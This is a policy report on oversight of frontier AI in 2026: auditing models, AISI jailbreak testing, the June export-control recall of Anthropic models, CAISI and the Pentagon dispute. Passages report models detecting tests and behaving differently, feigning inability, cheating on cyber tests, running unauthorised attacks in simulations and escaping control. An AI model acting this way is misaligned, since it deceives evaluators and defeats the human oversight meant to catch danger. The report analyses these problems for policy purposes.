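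Embedded assessors could learn much of what AISI cannot, including how a company trains its models and what it does with them before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than any earlier arrangement. An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An assessor permanently on site is well placed to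 notice such changes.

Very few organisations do this work. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, has investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and was due to review AISI. If its methods have a blind spot, several companies and a government institute could share it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more work for outside assessors, and three of OpenAI's four assessors employ co-authors of the paper, though this doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

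### Licensed private certifiers

Embedded assessors have no legal standing, and a company could end the arrangement. Several proposals would give private assessors a legal basis without requiring governments to hire all the experts themselves.

Ball wants voluntary private certification instead of a central regulator. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. The certifiers would compete on cost and method, so a poor method would not bind the whole industry. Few developers will join if courts seldom hold them responsible for what customers do. But if courts often do, victims will lose a real chance of compensation whenever a certifier makes a mistake.

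Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed compulsory outside oversight in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence. This works well where accidents are frequent enough to count. For rare catastrophes, a government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without.

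Both plans let companies choose their checker, which encourages them to pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would limit this risk with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and companies. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license the auditors. Companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice.

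Pollution auditing offers some experimental evidence on how to choose and pay auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year trial with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but the results suggest that how auditors are paid matters at least as much as their expertise.

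### From finding flaws to preventing harm

No one has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI testing. The case for AISI is that it finds flaws, companies fix them, and people are therefore safer. There is good evidence for the first two steps. The third holds only if criminals would otherwise have found the same flaws, the company would not have found them itself, and criminals cannot switch to another flaw or another model.

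The number of remaining flaws makes a great difference. Suppose a model has *N* equally obscure flaws and an attacker finds any given one at a rate of *r* per hour. On average the attacker needs 1/(*Nr*) hours to find the first. If testers find *k* flaws and the company closes them, that time grows by a factor of

*N* / (*N* − *k*).

Closing five flaws delays the attacker by less than 3 percent if there are 200, but makes the search six times as long if there are only six. AISI found new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, so the model may be closer to the case with 200 flaws.

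Safeguards have nevertheless improved a lot. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In the simple model above, a 40-fold rise means closing 39 of every 40 flaws. A company could hardly do that by fixing reported cases one at a time, so most of the gain probably came from rebuilding the safeguards as a whole. AISI's reports may have guided that work, but companies also do extensive testing of their own (for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for jailbreaks), and nobody has separated the two effects.

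Attackers can also use models that anyone can download, whose safeguards are easier to remove. In 2026 AISI found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A stronger safeguard on a closed model therefore gives defenders some extra months, which can help a great deal if they use the time to repair their systems.

AISI's effect is hard to measure because there is no good comparison group. Companies that accept testing are probably more careful than those that refuse, so comparing the two would overstate the effect. Comparing harm before and after 2023 would understate it, because models have become far more capable since then. Two teams could at least estimate how many flaws remain, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If AISI found 20 flaws and a second team working separately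 found 15, of which 5 were the same, the total would be about 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams would have found 30 of these, leaving about 30 unknown. Teams with similar training tend to find the same flaws, so the true number would probably be higher. OpenAI now has four assessors and could ask two of them to try this.

### Dependence on access

Evaluators who need a company's permission may start to protect the relationship by choosing easier questions, softening findings or accepting delays. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Legal powers would not fully solve this. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners have legal powers, yet a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009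 found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks.

The public record gives some reason to think that AISI has resisted the pressure. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later OpenAI gave AISI its next model to test before release. Taxpayers fund AISI, so losing one company's cooperation would not threaten its budget, and a company that shut it out would have to explain why. But this is a single case, and only AISI and the companies know what AISI chose not to publish. AISI has also never publicly asked a company to delay a launch, which would be a much harder test of the relationship.

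### Models that notice the test

The other worry, which Rost (2026) describes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's internals does not solve this. Regulators can normally make a secretive company disclose more, but that does not help when a model behaves well only under test, because the company may not know the truth either. Rost acknowledges that the paper's comparison of six oversight arrangements rests on one person's ratings, but AISI considers the problem serious enough to research.

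A model can pretend to be unable to break into a network, so a result showing that it is harmless deserves much less trust than one showing that it broke in. It cannot fake a break-in if the testers check how it was done, which they need to do because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber tests. AISI's results on Zero Energy therefore stand. Tests of a model's conduct are less reliable, whether the result is good or bad. After the July incident, AISI could not establish when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional exercise.

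One response is to monitor models in everyday use, where there are fewer signs of a test. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and concluded that too little monitoring happens between laboratory testing and everyday use. They propose an international monitoring body, funded from outside the industry, to collect public evidence such as conversations that users share. Their methods are untested, and they accept that the most informative records, such as a company's internal logs, are private. Embedded assessors might be able to read those logs if their agreement with the company covers them.

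## US government intervention in AI model releases in 2026

AISI depends on companies' cooperation, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening. No American law requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials relied on export controls, which they had previously used mainly to keep advanced chips out of China.

### The order of 12 June

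The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was for cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

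The government began easing the controls after two weeks. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, CNA reported, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter described by The Indian Express (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases. The agreement covers releases of future models, although Commerce had acted over a flaw in one model's safeguards.

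### A licence requirement by private letter

When Commerce wants to restrict an export, it normally publishes a rule that applies to everybody. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets it send one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that the company needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Under a related rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign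 staff.

Commerce did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the basis was plausible, and his view carries some weight because he had filed a brief on Anthropic's side in an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. But the strength of the legal basis depends on what Commerce meant to control.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, would be the easiest thing to control. But customers use the models on remote servers and never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected only foreign staff, possibly including the people Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. Commerce could also have meant to control dangerous outputs, because the export rules cover information needed to develop or use restricted items such as hacking tools. That aim would justify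 cutting off every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

Anthropic's description of the order suggests a broader restriction, a ban on any use of the models by foreigners. This reading has the weakest legal support. Export rules have not traditionally applied to people abroad who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to some kinds of remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law already covered them.

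Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The order also contrasted with the administration's policy in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap a Biden-era export rule for AI, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Companies that sold encryption software in the 1990s faced strict export controls, but they could read the rules. In June 2026 other AI companies did not know whether the same order might reach them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's client guide, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to determine their users' nationality.

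### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

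According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

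The company also argued that if the government recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything. Test results support this, since by the end of 2025 AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had tried. Anthropic had warned when it launched Fable that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch abuse by monitoring customers' use of the model. Commerce did not say how weak a model's safeguards had to be to justify a recall, and a government that wanted to recall models on those grounds would need to set that threshold.

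Both sides agreed that someone had bypassed the safeguards and disagreed mainly about how much harm this made possible. The government could have tested this by giving GPT-5.5 the same task. Officials were right to take the warning seriously, because an investor in Anthropic has little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in the company's product. Suspending a model while experts check it is close to the kind of decision Collingridge preferred, because officials can reverse it quickly, as they did here.

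The order still caused serious disruption. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access without warning or explanation. The public could not judge whether the order had made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted those capabilities could have used another company's model in the meantime.

Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, provided the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

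### Vetted customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no order, but at the government's request it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". The government may have treated the two companies differently because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic, by Sacks's account, had turned one down.

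Officials continued to clear customers after June. In a lawsuit over public records, the government later listed 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that named the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. If the companies supplied those lists, officials may have mostly approved customers rather than chosen them. Either way, they published no criteria. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable to banks and software companies, and those left out could not find out why.

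### The sidelining of CAISI

The government already had an office for judging such disputes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

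According to Transformer, people with access to the president decided the matter by competing for influence. They included Sacks, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring the models. Deciding this way let the government act quickly, because only a few senior people had to agree and they did not have to wait for a technical finding or publish their reasons.

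CAISI had been losing influence since the spring. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by *Hindustan Times*, describes the dispute behind this instruction. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security agencies to have more say. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work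 that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

Some test results may be worth keeping secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help people who want to do the same. But CAISI had published useful findings before, such as its 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Officials described the halt as temporary, yet it was still in force in November. Americans who disagree about a model's dangers can now read AISI's reports but not those of their own government.

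In the autumn CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that nobody permanently held Fall's job and that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. The AP put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, not counting its temporary loan.

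Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and influence. The June decision lends some support to the second view, because people near the president had more influence on it than the people who had tested the model. But a centre that does not publish its results and whose leader lacks job security is poorly placed to contradict the White House. If CAISI had published an assessment in June, it could have settled most of the argument between Sacks and Anthropic.

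A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law and authorise up to $20 million a year. That would protect the centre from a hostile administration better than a larger budget alone. The bill would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings.

### The framework nobody may read

The June executive order also called for a standing process for reviewing models before release. The White House announced in early August that it had completed one. It is voluntary, and CBS News (2026) reported that companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. The administration did not publish the framework's text, name the participating companies or say which models it covers.

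Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without any law authorizing it. That overstates what is known, because the framework is formally voluntary, although every company invited to take part knows what happened to Anthropic in June.

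The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Apart from the 28 messages about trusted partners, there were two documents:

- The first was the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government said that releasing it could cause grave damage to national security. It also relied on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and on its right to keep internal deliberations private.
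- The second was a draft of an executive order, dated 24 May. The government cited this as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework. It withheld the draft because it contained internal discussion and legal advice.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian report on the lawsuit, explains that a set of benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models was classified but the framework was not. A spokesman had replied to complaints by saying that unclassified material would not necessarily go to everyone. The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act protects only classified information, so unless the government has since classified the framework, a court may reject that ground.

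Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the scheme's legal basis or the rules companies must follow. Drug companies know what the FDA will require before they apply. Unless the legal basis and rules are published, outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies they like and dislike the same way, which is the main thing people want to know after June.

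### A FINRA for AI, and the September accord

The administration also considered a more conventional regulator. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that Wiles was reviewing a plan for an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and fines them. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The AI body would also report to the commission. The plan responded to AI companies' complaints that the White House had been inconsistent and to banks' worries about cyberattacks.

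A body like FINRA could hire specialists at industry salaries, which would ease the shortage of expertise that hurt the FAA. It would also give companies written rules and somebody to appeal to. But it would be at clear risk of capture, because the companies would pay for it and know more than its supervisors. FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires nearly all of them to join. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI companies, they could stay out.

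After a series of reports about AI agents escaping their makers' control, Trump took a lighter approach on 29 September, signing a voluntary agreement with leading companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose the auditors who will check those controls. Three months from signing to hiring auditors is still fast compared with the 44 months that the EU took to reach the point of fining anyone over chatbots. But the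 accord leaves out the steps that took the EU so long, such as agreeing on duties that bind every company and penalties for breaking them.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Many people suspected that the June order was a punishment because the government, a federal judge later found, had already tried to punish Anthropic that year. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history.

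American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

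On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security needs. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. The following day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

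The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, a senior official there, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it wanted a say in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called to ask, an arrangement that would work poorly in a battle. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close here".

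### Two courts, two answers

Two federal laws let officials exclude risky suppliers, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. The company had to challenge the two actions in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court (Lin) | D.C. Circuit appeals court (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
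| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, even without hostile intent |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's views |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
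| Label still in force? | No | Yes |

Lin found that the government had abandoned its main technical argument. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the continuing contract talks and the government's later interest in Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

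In April, the appeals judges in Washington had refused to suspend the label during the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the September ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could build its restrictions into Claude through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it.

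This argument is better than the one about sabotage because training happens before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model, but AISI's experience suggests that no test can show how a model will behave in every situation. The court also cited instances in which Claude refused government users' requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these. A 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government's lawyers stressed in California, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version made for national security work.

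Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems, and that the ruling left contractors to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon against Lin's decision. He agreed that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

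The loss in Washington matters more in practice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to keep treating the label as binding, regardless of the outcome in California. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

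### Security measure or punishment

The Pentagon had a sound reason to stop buying Claude for weapons systems if it could not accept Anthropic's terms. Lin agreed that it may choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But that does not explain why Hegseth barred even companies that sell the Pentagon boots or fuel from using Claude in their accounts departments, or why he did so before his staff had written down the risk. Michael's memorandum also lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that raised the risk, which makes it hard to accept the appeals court's view that the dispute was only about a contract term. The best reading of the evidence is that a real disagreement over procurement turned into a punishment. This is misuse of oversight power, although the appeals court has so far upheld the part of it that rests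 on the 2018 law.

The evidence on whether the June order was vindictive is more mixed. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". But the order followed a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials also held back an OpenAI model, though they had no feud with that company. The Pentagon has defended its label in two courts, while Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, and a vindictive government would probably have kept them longer.

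So the June order looks more like a hasty security decision by people who already distrusted the company. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, no judge had to examine the government's evidence the way Lin examined the Pentagon's. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining publicly what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.
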